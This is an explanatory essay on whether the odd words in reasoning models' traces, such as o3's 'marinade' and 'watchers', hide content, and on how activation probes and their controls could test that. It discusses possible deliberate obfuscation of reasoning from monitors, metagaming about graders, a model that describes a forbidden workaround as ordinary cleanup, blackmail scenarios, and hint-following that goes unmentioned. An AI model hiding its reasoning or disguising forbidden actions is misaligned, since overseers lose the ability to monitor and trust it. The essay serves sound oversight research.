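# Probing a Model's Activations to Test Whether Odd Words in Its Reasoning Hide Content

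## Odd words in reasoning traces and the explanations on offer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. People can read this text, which makes it one of the few ways to learn why an AI system acts as it does. In some models, however, training has left the trace full of words that no human solver would put there, such as "marinade" in the middle of a science question or "vantage" where a verb should be. These words may be noise, or they may carry part of the calculation in a form that readers miss, either because the model has developed a private shorthand or because the wording serves to hide something. Researchers can test for this by examining the numbers the model computes while writing the text. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from those numbers.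 If a probe can recover the result of a sub-problem from the numbers computed at "marinade", and nobody could have guessed that result from the text, the word is worth investigating further.

### From tokens to activations

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text. A model writes its reasoning trace in the same way, so what it wrote a thousand tokens ago can still affect what it writes next. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) compares the trace to showing one's working.

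The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and the model uses its final value to compute probabilities for the next token. "Activations" is a broader term for the vectors the model computes along the way, at each layer and token position.

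Each position also passes information to later ones through the KV cache, which stores two further vectors for each token at every layer, a key and a value. The keys determine which values later positions read. An empty-looking word could matter because the cache holds thousands of numbers for its position, whereas one choice from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens conveys less than 18 bits. Whatever the model stored there while writing "marinade" remains available to later steps, whether or not a reader could infer it from the word.

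Two kinds of training shape the trace. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example texts token by token, so an odd word counts as an error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each final answer but not the wording of the reasoning before it. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable traces let overseers watch for an intent to misbehave, and they warn that this opportunity may be fragile.

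### The vocabulary of o3 and GPT-5

The best-known odd words come from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of 2025, and its successor GPT-5. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects several o3 excerpts. One includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then cycles through "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" ten times or more. In another, o3 keeps repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes "Ok I'm going insane", and after "Let's step back" resumes the task in fairly normal English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a GPT-5 trace from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the line "Ear illusions." appears alone between remarks about finishing some code.

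1a3orn reports that one such word, "marinade", appears 8,344 times as often in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary human text, and 6,943 times as often in its traces on alignment tests. These ratios are so high in large part because people rarely write "marinade", and they don't show how often the word appears in a typical trace. They do rule out the possibility that someone just picked a few unusual examples.

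Some of the odd words make rough sense in context. In an o3 trace about whether anyone will notice a rule violation, "They can inspect vantage of conversation" seems to mean that someone can see the record. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines this sort of use in o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Across five test environments, Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside that story. The words were rare early in training but became more frequent, and a growing share of the uses pointed to outside oversight. GPT-5 similarly applies "Redwood", the name of a safety research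 organisation, to almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation.

The two kinds of word call for different searches. A count of rare words will find "marinade" at once but miss "scoreboard", an ordinary English word in a plausible place. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to notice the shift. For anyone worried about concealment, words like "scoreboard" look more interesting than words like "marinade" because they concern who is watching.

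### Six explanations

1a3orn sets out six possible causes and stresses that several may operate together.

One possible explanation is that the model has developed a more efficient private language. Training may slightly shift the meanings of words, as with "watchers" for whoever might read the trace, and these shifts accumulate. If so, the odd words' frequencies should follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, the steep curve relating rank to frequency in human languages, and deleting the words should badly damage performance.

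The words could instead be accidental by-products, or "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for features that come along with selected ones. RLVR doesn't identify which step earned the reward, so if a model has a good idea, stumbles over a word several times and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the idea and the stumble. Deleting the words should then have little or no effect on performance. 1a3orn adds that an analysis of the model's internals might find that these tokens have unusually little causal connection to the rest of the trace. In reply to the post, a reader quoted a remark from Meta about training a coding model that is consistent with this explanation. Meta said that gibberish usually lowered reward and faded at first, but could increase again later once some successful attempts happened to contain it.

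A third possibility is that the words carry no reasoning but still help a model that is stuck. After a few hundred tokens of filler, the model may be less likely to return to its old approach. If so, odd words should appear in long blocks, and removing them should lower performance somewhat, or at least lower the chance that one of several attempts succeeds. Models with tools should produce fewer odd words because they have other ways to get unstuck. The "going insane" excerpt fits this explanation better than any other.

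Another explanation is deliberate obfuscation, which is why the topic is a safety concern. If o3 used odd words to hide its reasoning from people, they should be most common where it has something to hide. But "marinade" appears about a sixth less often on alignment tests than on science questions. 1a3orn also sees no mechanism that would produce the habit as long as developers do not train on the content of the trace. A model could in theory scatter the words everywhere as cover, but 1a3orn thinks this would take implausible consistency. The argument seems right for "marinade", but it rests on averages for single words, which could mask a small number of traces where the same word serves another purpose.

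Odd words could arise through natural drift, which needs no purpose. The language of people isolated on an island for four centuries changes without becoming better suited to island life. If drift fully explained the odd words, penalising them should not reduce performance. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language and reported a slight loss of performance. This is weak evidence about odd words, since mixing English and Chinese is different from using odd words, and Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages.

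The last candidate explanation is a clash between learned habits. Two routines that each work well alone are triggered together and produce muddled output, like a person putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. If so, odd language should appear mostly on unusual questions, particularly ones that join two hard topics, and should not increase much over training. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common during o3's training, which is evidence against this explanation for those words, but a clash could still account for some of the loops.

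The cause of an odd word may also change during training. 1a3orn imagines a word that begins as a by-product, survives because it happens to clear the context, and ends up carrying real reasoning. In that case, a result from one checkpoint would hold only for that checkpoint. Several of the predictions also depend on deleting the odd words, and a model may do worse after a deletion simply because the edited text no longer resembles its own.

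### What reward for answers alone permits

Sullivan and Koller ask whether RLVR by itself can push a model away from human language, and they begin with a definition. Let P be the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a prompt x, and π the distribution that the model produces. Language drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

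The quantity is zero when the model writes exactly as people do. It grows as the model gives less probability to things people would write, and is infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability.

Their first theorem is that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. The proof takes a model that responds to each prompt with the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It then mixes this behaviour into the starting model in ever larger proportions. Drift grows without bound, but expected reward never falls below its starting value because the added answers are right. The second theorem is that drift under SFT has a finite limit, because every checkpoint must fit the example texts at least as well as the starting model did, and those texts lie at a fixed distance from human language.

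Both results concern what training allows. Sullivan and Koller add that RLVR does not in itself cause drift, and that a particular SFT run might drift further than a particular RLVR run.

Under the third theorem, for any cap on drift, some looser cap permits a higher expected reward. This result is more ambitious than the first two and arguably easier to read too much into.

The proof does not establish that readable traces must reduce performance. The model that maximises reward puts all its probability on the best answer. It therefore gives zero probability to other answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite even if every trace is flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that a human-looking trace has changed its meaning if it now leads to a different answer. This reply is somewhat convincing when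 the trace repeats a common human mistake and the right answer follows anyway, but not when the model writes a correct, readable argument that most people would have missed. How much readability reduces performance in practice remains an open question, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

Their experiments test a narrower hypothesis, that drift appears when RLVR has to discover new behaviour but not when the starting model can already do the task. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with RLVR and with SFT, using five random seeds for each. To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and had three other small models guess the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question.

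| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.02 |

The accuracy before training combines each model's first and last answers, because untrained models tend to keep writing and invent further questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Its RLVR traces were as readable as its SFT traces. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their RLVR traces were harder to follow than their SFT traces, even between checkpoints of similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR from different seeds were also worse at reading one another's traces than those trained with SFT. Each RLVR run apparently drifted in its own direction, so a model trained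 from a different seed may be a poor translator.

The comparison covers only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its familiarity with the task. The drift is also mild. A typical Llama trace gives "the cost of the dog" as $100 when $100 is the price of grooming it, which is a careless reference but much less strange than "marinade". The guessing test also doesn't isolate strange wording. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) observe in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that a locally coherent trace can skip steps that only a strong reader could fill in. A weak reader would fail the test on such a trace too.

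### Is illegibility the default?

Bronson Schoen, co-author of the metagaming study, argues that word meanings shift by default when training rewards outcomes and nobody intervenes. Schoen cites o3 before its safety training, Meta's gibberish, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 whose developers reported poor readability and mixed languages. Where traces are clean, Schoen suspects that the developer put pressure on them, perhaps by accident, or started from an earlier model's clean traces. Schoen compares o3's traces from before safety training to hurried personal notes, written in a shorthand that nobody else could read.

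1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, regard o3 as the outlier. They point out that traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi read much more like ordinary English, although some of those models are more capable than o3. The shorthand that does appear may come from human notes. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg" in logic puzzles, even though "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one, which would be odd if the shorthand had developed under pressure to be efficient. nostalgebraist also objects that no trace could count against Schoen's argument if illegible traces support it and legible ones merely reveal hidden countermeasures. The objection is fair, but outsiders seldom know what a developer did to its traces, so the legible models are weak evidence for either side.

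Neither position is likely to explain the whole vocabulary on its own. The loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to come largely from o3's later safety training, which applied SFT to the trace itself, but "watchers" had begun to change its meaning before then.

Much of the evidence from outside OpenAI once came from a 2025 paper by Jose, who posts as Jozdien, on illegible traces in DeepSeek R1 and other open models. nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured server had caused the illegibility. Companies that host open models sometimes make this mistake, and R1 then produces what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a". nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the same code on the same 100 science questions, with three attempts at each and GPT-4o again grading legibility. The only intended change was the hosting company,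 from Targon to Novita.

Mean illegibility fell from 4.31 to 2.28. No trace scored above 5, whereas a substantial share of the originals had scored above 7. Wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both companies appear to have served the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so users could not have spotted the problem from the label on the service. Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims, but maintained that illegible text might still help a model somewhat, even where legible text would help more.

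In hindsight, Jose wished to have made a simple check, measuring each server's accuracy before interpreting its traces. This check matters at least as much for probing, because a faulty setup corrupts activations along with text, and a probe could then pick up a pattern at the odd words that training did not cause. The odd vocabulary in o3's traces does not look like random corruption. In one published set of o3 transcripts, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" fall within the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade", and random corruption would be unlikely to repeat one phrase so often.

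Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found non-Latin script in 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead describes the main change as traces that are shorter and more often empty or nearly so, which leaves a monitor less to read. On a test with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI also judged Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" than its predecessor's, because Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI considers this not necessarily deliberate and found no evidence of steganographic reasoning, which is reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text.

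The same system card does weaken one argument against deliberate obfuscation, because it shows that Astra can shape its trace on request far better than earlier models could. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The ability to do this on instruction in 2026 does little to explain why o3 wrote "marinade" in 2025, but it makes deliberate obfuscation harder to dismiss in later models.

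### No open model with the o3 vocabulary

Probing requires access to a model's activations, and OpenAI has not released the weights of o3 or GPT-5. It has released the weights of another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, which would have been the natural substitute, but the researchers who documented o3's odd vocabulary did not observe it in that model. Schoen guesses that OpenAI filtered the words out at some point after GPT-OSS-120B had learned from a larger model's outputs.

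Outsiders can therefore read o3's odd words but cannot examine the activations behind them, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a study that probes them either. Most of the available evidence comes from other models, including open models that calculate over meaningless tokens and models that researchers have deliberately taught to hide something.

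## What tests on the text leave undecided, and what activations can add

Researchers who cannot see a model's activations can still edit its reasoning trace. They can delete the odd words or paraphrase the passage around them, let the model continue, and check whether it still reaches the right answer. The proposed explanations for odd words predict different results, but in practice almost any outcome fits several of them.

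### Deleting and paraphrasing odd words

If the odd words hid content, deleting them would lower accuracy, but accuracy could also fall for other reasons. The words may have been shorthand for an intermediate result. They may also have had no content and only given the model more computation, since each extra token means another pass through the layers. Jose, commenting on 1a3orn's typology, leaned towards something like this and expected a small loss if the words disappeared. The model may also have done worse because the edited text was unfamiliar.

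A result of no drop after deleting a word is also hard to interpret. The word may have repeated something elsewhere in the trace, or the model may have worked it out again. Plenty of ordinary text may be equally dispensable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a remark that much of the text in reasoning traces is not useful and can be removed.

Experiments on open models show that a drop in accuracy can be misleading. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models could all solve, altered each model's own trace at one of five points, and sampled eight continuations. In one condition, they made a reasoning step unreadable by inserting random characters until these made up a third of it. The models mostly recovered, although such noise could lengthen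 the trace by more than 200%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy even though it kept the content. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which help a model catch its own mistakes. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to the chosen point, while the random characters affected a single step. Even so, if paraphrasing o3's traces lowered its accuracy, researchers would have to rule out the loss of such ordinary phrases before suspecting that odd words like "marinade" hid content.

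A better design, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to paraphrase a growing share of each trace and record how often the model still gives its original answer. If the wording held a hidden message, a partial paraphrase would corrupt it, and the model would have to rebuild its reasoning from the point where the paraphrase stopped. Agreement with the original answer should then stay flat or fall as the paraphrased share grows. Instead, it mostly rose smoothly, which counts against hidden messages in the models of the time, though these predate o3 and its odd vocabulary.

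Retraining a model to reason in paraphrased text avoids the problem of unfamiliar text. For *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, researchers took 10,000 correct mathematical traces from an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, and trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason in the paraphrased style. The retrained model normally writes this way, so a loss of accuracy would be much harder to attribute to unfamiliar text. The result was evidence against heavy reliance on hidden reasoning in that checkpoint. Only OpenAI could repeat the experiment with o3.

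Another weakness of deletion is that models write the deleted content again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled the trace, repeatedly cutting it at a sentence and having the model continue from there, until the sentence's content no longer reappeared. They then measured the effect on the outcome. They also tested inserting sentences, some that the model itself had produced at that point and others that were handwritten or taken from other traces. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, those the model had produced at that point sometimes cut the rate of blackmail to zero, while the other sentences had small and unstable effects.

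This method would need changes before it could work on odd words. Macar and colleagues decide whether content has reappeared by comparing sentence embeddings, vectors that represent a sentence's ordinary meaning. If o3 replaced a deleted "marinade" with "overshadow" and the two words served the same function, an embedding model trained on human text would probably miss the equivalence.

### Putting the odd words in a prompt

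In an informal test described in an online discussion, a user put the odd words in the request instead of altering o3's trace. The user asked o3 to invent a sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and "vantage" through the instructions. o3 did not comment on these words in its displayed reasoning, but it did remark on other stray words, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", when the user substituted them. The user tentatively concluded that the odd words act like padding, which shifts the activations in some simple direction but has no meaning.

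A second user tried the same "glitch" prompt and got a much weaker reaction, a single remark about wanting a "glitchy feel". This user also tried near-synonyms of the odd words, including "renounce sauce renounce visions". o3 said only that the request mentioned renouncing references, though the request did not. The choice of words may explain much of the contrast in the first test, since a glitch-themed sudoku is easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one. Both users were reading summaries of o3's reasoning, which could have left out a comment on the odd words.

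More runs would show whether the effect is real, but probably not what it means. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange reasoning traces, Schoen objects that OpenAI's models treat the prompt and the reasoning as separate channels. A model could have learned to use "marinade" in its own trace without learning to respond to it in a user's message. nostalgebraist had given some weight to o3's apparent confusion when asked about its own vocabulary, but more to its looping, as when it wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. Schoen's objection seems right about the prompt tests. The loops are better evidence that some of the text doesn't contribute to the reasoning, but they are not evidence about an odd word that appears once.

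### Identity and position

An odd word can affect later steps through its identity or its position. The model may use "marinade" as a symbol, so that replacing it with "vantage" would change those steps. Or later steps may use what the model stored in the KV cache at that token, in which case the word itself may be almost arbitrary.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of written steps that work for a program but mislead a reader. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that needs the earlier terms to compute the next could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, as long as it subtracts ten from every term before using it. It would calculate just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would think them wrong. Models can also succeed with steps that are wrong on any reading.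 In the experiments in *Beyond Semantics*, models trained from scratch on entirely correct traces sometimes reached correct solutions through invalid traces.

The model can store information at a token's position even when the token's identity carries none. In *HybridThinker* (2026), a system for reducing the memory that reasoning takes up, the model processes the same fixed series of special tokens after each reasoning step. The keys and values at those tokens hold a compressed summary of the step. Because the tokens never change, reading them reveals nothing about a particular step. *HybridThinker* trains the model to use the tokens this way, so it shows that the arrangement can work but leaves open whether RLVR ever produces it at a word like "marinade". *Beyond Speedup* (2026) combines the value vectors from a finished trace into a score that helps predict whether the answer is correct,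 which hints that stored vectors are informative even without such special tokens.

Deleting "marinade" removes both the symbol and the position. Swapping it for another single token removes the symbol but keeps a position there. However, the model then computes new activations from the new word, which might not trigger the same calculation. A harmless swap is therefore decent evidence that the word's identity doesn't matter, while a harmful one could mean that the model needed either the symbol or the calculation at that position.

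### How much one word can carry

The choice of one word from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. In practice it carries far less, because a model is hardly ever equally likely to choose every word. If it picks among eight equally likely odd words, each pick carries 3 bits. A whole number from 0 to 99 takes about 6.6 bits, so specifying one would take at least three such words.

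Unequal odds lower the figure further. The average number of bits is the entropy of the choice,

H = − Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the probability of each word w. If one of the eight words has a probability of 99% and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, find that reasoning traces contain many low-entropy tokens of this kind, in recurring phrases that give the reasoning its structure, alongside higher-entropy tokens specific to the problem. A stock phrase like "they parted disclaim marinade" looks more like the first sort. If its opening word all but fixes the rest, the four words amount to roughly one choice.

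The entropy of the model's next-token distribution thus limits how much information a word can add to the preceding text for an observer who has that text and can run the model. The limit can be higher for other readers. Suppose a model always writes "marinade" when an intermediate result is even and "vantage" when it is odd. Given the prompt, the next word is certain, so its entropy is zero. Someone who knows the code but hasn't seen the prompt still learns one bit from the word.

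A choice among eight words carries at most 3 bits, but a hundred such choices can carry 300, so a low limit per word doesn't rule out a hidden channel. Ordinary prose offers the same opportunity. A commenter on 1a3orn's post points out that a "firm" plan could as easily be called robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, which also makes eight options. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to give them a second, coded meaning. That argument is somewhat convincing for "robust" but less so for "marinade", whose ordinary meaning is of no use in a chemistry question.

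### What activations cannot add

In the strict sense of information theory, activations contain no information that the text lacks, even though the KV cache has room for far more than 17.6 bits at each position.

An activation at position i is the result of a fixed calculation on the tokens up to that point:

hᵢ = g(x₁, …, xᵢ)

Here g stands for the model's weights and architecture, and x₁ to xᵢ include the prompt. Anyone with the weights and the text can compute hᵢ exactly. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that a calculation on some data cannot increase what the data reveal about anything else. For any fact Y, then,

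I(Y; hᵢ) ≤ I(Y; x₁, …, xᵢ)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Random sampling makes no exception, because each word the model draws becomes part of the text. The KV cache makes none either: Levy and colleagues note that it only saves the model from recomputing what the tokens already determine.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues assumed that BERT, an early language model, never gives two different inputs exactly the same vectors. If so, its vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Under this definition of information, looking for grammar in the vectors is pointless, because the answer is known in advance. They suggested that researchers instead define precisely how easy information is to extract, and left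 that task to others.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which reveals as much as its decrypted version to an observer with unlimited computing power but almost nothing to anyone else. Their measure therefore depends on what the observer can compute.

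They describe the observer by a predictive family V, a set of functions that the observer is able to use. Each function f takes some evidence x and returns a probability for every possible value y of the fact Y. The family must also allow the observer to ignore the evidence, so that having more of it never hurts. The uncertainty that remains after the observer has made the best use of the evidence is

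H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

The expression inside the brackets is a penalty, which is large when f gave the true value a low probability. E averages it over cases, and the infimum picks out the lowest average penalty that the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no evidence, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

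If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is narrower, computation can increase it, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

The same holds for a language model's activations. By the time a model writes "marinade", it may have worked on a sub-problem across dozens of layers and hundreds of tokens. A simple probe might recover the result from the activations at that position, even though a person would need an hour to work it out from the same text.

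"Beyond surface meaning" can now have a definition. Let S be the visible text up to and including the odd word, with the prompt, and let h be the activation at that word. The information about Y that lies beyond surface meaning is the gain

G = H_V(Y | S) − H_V(Y | S, h)

The first term, the surface baseline, is the uncertainty that remains when a reader has only the text. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the same reader also has the activation. The formula adapts one that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used in *Conditional probing* to measure what a model's vectors reveal about a word's grammar beyond what the word itself reveals.

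The second term needs to include both S and h because the common shortcut, scoring one probe on the activation and another on the baseline and then subtracting, can mislead, as Hewitt and colleagues show. Suppose a vector encodes a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word alone doesn't determine it. The vector scores worse than the word, so subtracting gives a negative result even though the vector supplies the information the word lacks. Similarly, an activation at "marinade" could contain one crucial sub-result but little of what a reader would know from the text.

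The choice of V matters just as much. If only a crude program, such as a word counter, reads the text, nearly everything in the activations will seem to lie beyond surface meaning. A sensible family would let a strong language model read the text and allow only a simple probe on the activation. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of family open, so anyone reporting a gain needs to say what read the text. Training the probe, and keeping it from learning the task by itself, is a separate problem.

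### A value that came from the prompt

An invented example shows how a large gain can mean nothing. A set of prompts asks for the postage on a parcel, varying only its weight, which is equally likely to be any whole number of kilograms from 1 to 100. Every trace begins "Need zone first. Marinade. Check table." A probe on the activation at "Marinade" reduces the uncertainty about the weight to 0.4 bits.

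The probe gives no information about the weight beyond what the prompt already states. It appears to gain 6.2 bits only when the baseline is a reader who sees the trace alone and has 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the weight. A reader who also sees the prompt has no uncertainty left to reduce. The model carried the number forward from the prompt, as it might at any token, and the probe would quite possibly have found it at "Check" too. The word "Marinade" carries no information here, since it is the same in every trace.

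Facts that take some working out are better targets for the probe, though the reader's ability still matters. If the probe recovered the postage before it appeared in the trace, a reader who could do the multiplication could still work it out from the text alone. The probe's gain over the text is interesting when the answer is hard to derive from the prompt and the trace doesn't reveal it.

Rerunning the trace without its prompt would help to separate identity from position, though this is an inference from the definitions above, not a published result. A researcher would feed the finished traces back into the model without their prompts, record the activations at the odd word, and train a new probe to recover the weight from them. A new probe is needed because removing the prompt changes the activations generally, which could by itself make the old probe fail.

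In the parcel example the new probe must fail, because the traces are identical and information about the weight reached the activations at "Marinade" only from the prompt. If the model had instead written "marinade" for parcels of up to 50 kilograms and "vantage" for heavier ones, the probe could recover one bit from the word, namely which half of the range the weight fell in. If other words in the trace also varied with the weight, the researcher would have to swap only the odd word and check whether the probe's output changed.

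The rerun would miss some codes. If "marinade" meant "ten less than the weight in the prompt", the value could be recovered only from the word and the prompt together. The rerun would then suggest that only position mattered. Keeping the prompt and swapping the word would be a partial check, though, as noted, a new word may trigger a different calculation.

In the nearest published experiment, Macar and colleagues moved traces between prompts and looked at answers instead of activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed growing portions of each trace after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. The written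 words, which were ordinary English, had carried the influence of the missing hint. They did find a difference in wording, with "Wait" appearing 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

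## Training a probe on odd words, and the controls it needs

To measure what an activation reveals beyond the text, researchers have to train a probe. This takes little effort, and a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. It is harder to rule out more ordinary explanations for why a probe might succeed, most of which have nothing to do with odd words.

### Choosing a fact and collecting activations

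A probe can detect only the fact it has learned to predict, so the researcher has to choose that fact in advance and know its true value for every trace. The fact could be an intermediate value, such as the number of brackets still open at each step of a bracket-matching task, or the arithmetic operation used in each step of a word problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes for both. The fact could also be the final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and could decode the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the trace could identify it, especially on easy recall questions.

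A planned action, such as cheating on a coding test, is probably the most useful target for a probe meant to detect concealment. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes probes for whether a model will intervene, which is a decision of the same general kind.

The fact should be one that the model has to work out, like the postage in the parcel example, and that it has not written down before the odd word.

The researcher then collects traces on many questions, finds the odd words, and records the residual stream at those words after each layer. If the tokenizer splits "marinade" into several tokens, the researcher would normally use the last one, because only its activation can reflect the whole word. Each occurrence yields one vector per layer, usually a few thousand numbers long, and a label for the value of the fact.

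### Fitting the probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained such probes on reasoning traces from two open models. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an intermediate result is even, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h̃ + b)

Here h̃ is the activation after standardisation, which rescales each of its numbers to have mean zero and unit variance across the training examples. The weights w and the offset b turn it into a single score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts that score into a probability. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

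J = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + (α/2) ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if the fact holds in example i and 0 if it doesn't. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second discourages large weights, because a probe with 4,000 weights and 500 examples could otherwise fit every coincidence in the data. For a fact with more than two values, the probe has a separate set of weights for each value.

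The researcher still has to choose the penalty strength α and the layer. Choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions would inflate the result, because the best of many scores is usually partly luck. *Why2Speak* avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data and saves the test questions for the final evaluation. Mehrafarin and Konstas choose α in the same way.

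Accuracy is a reasonable measure when both values of the fact are about equally common. Otherwise researchers often use AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A linear probe can find a fact if a flat boundary mostly separates activations with one value of the fact from the rest. Some simple facts don't meet this condition. If one direction in the activations records whether a first sub-result is odd, and another records whether a second one is, a linear probe can recover either fact but not whether the sum of the two sub-results is odd. The four combinations form a square, the two with an odd sum sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

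A successful probe's weights also don't reliably show how the model represents the fact, because some of them only cancel noise. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 between a probe's weights and the pattern by which the two classes differed, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Controls on the data

Activations from the same trace resemble one another. If one occurrence of "marinade" from a question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe may identify the question and reproduce its label. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of judgments about who wrote a text, also kept every AI-written version of a text together with its human original. For odd words, questions that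 differ only in their numbers should probably stay together too.

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows how it scores when there is nothing to find. If it still beats chance on new questions, the setup has a leak. Shuffling labels only among tokens at the same position can also catch a probe that merely detects position in the trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled each token by whether copying its activation into a run without written reasoning produced the right answer. This worked more often at early positions, so they shuffled the labels within each position to preserve its success rate. For LLaMA, the probes trained on shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for those trained on the real labels. If odd words cluster late in long traces, where the model is also more likely to be wrong, a probe for wrong answers would need this control.

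### Controls on the text

For the surface baseline, many studies train another logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted towards rarer words. This baseline can be hard to beat. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classifies the operations in reasoning steps. Its probes did better than word counts overall but slightly worse at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, because those steps use stock phrases.

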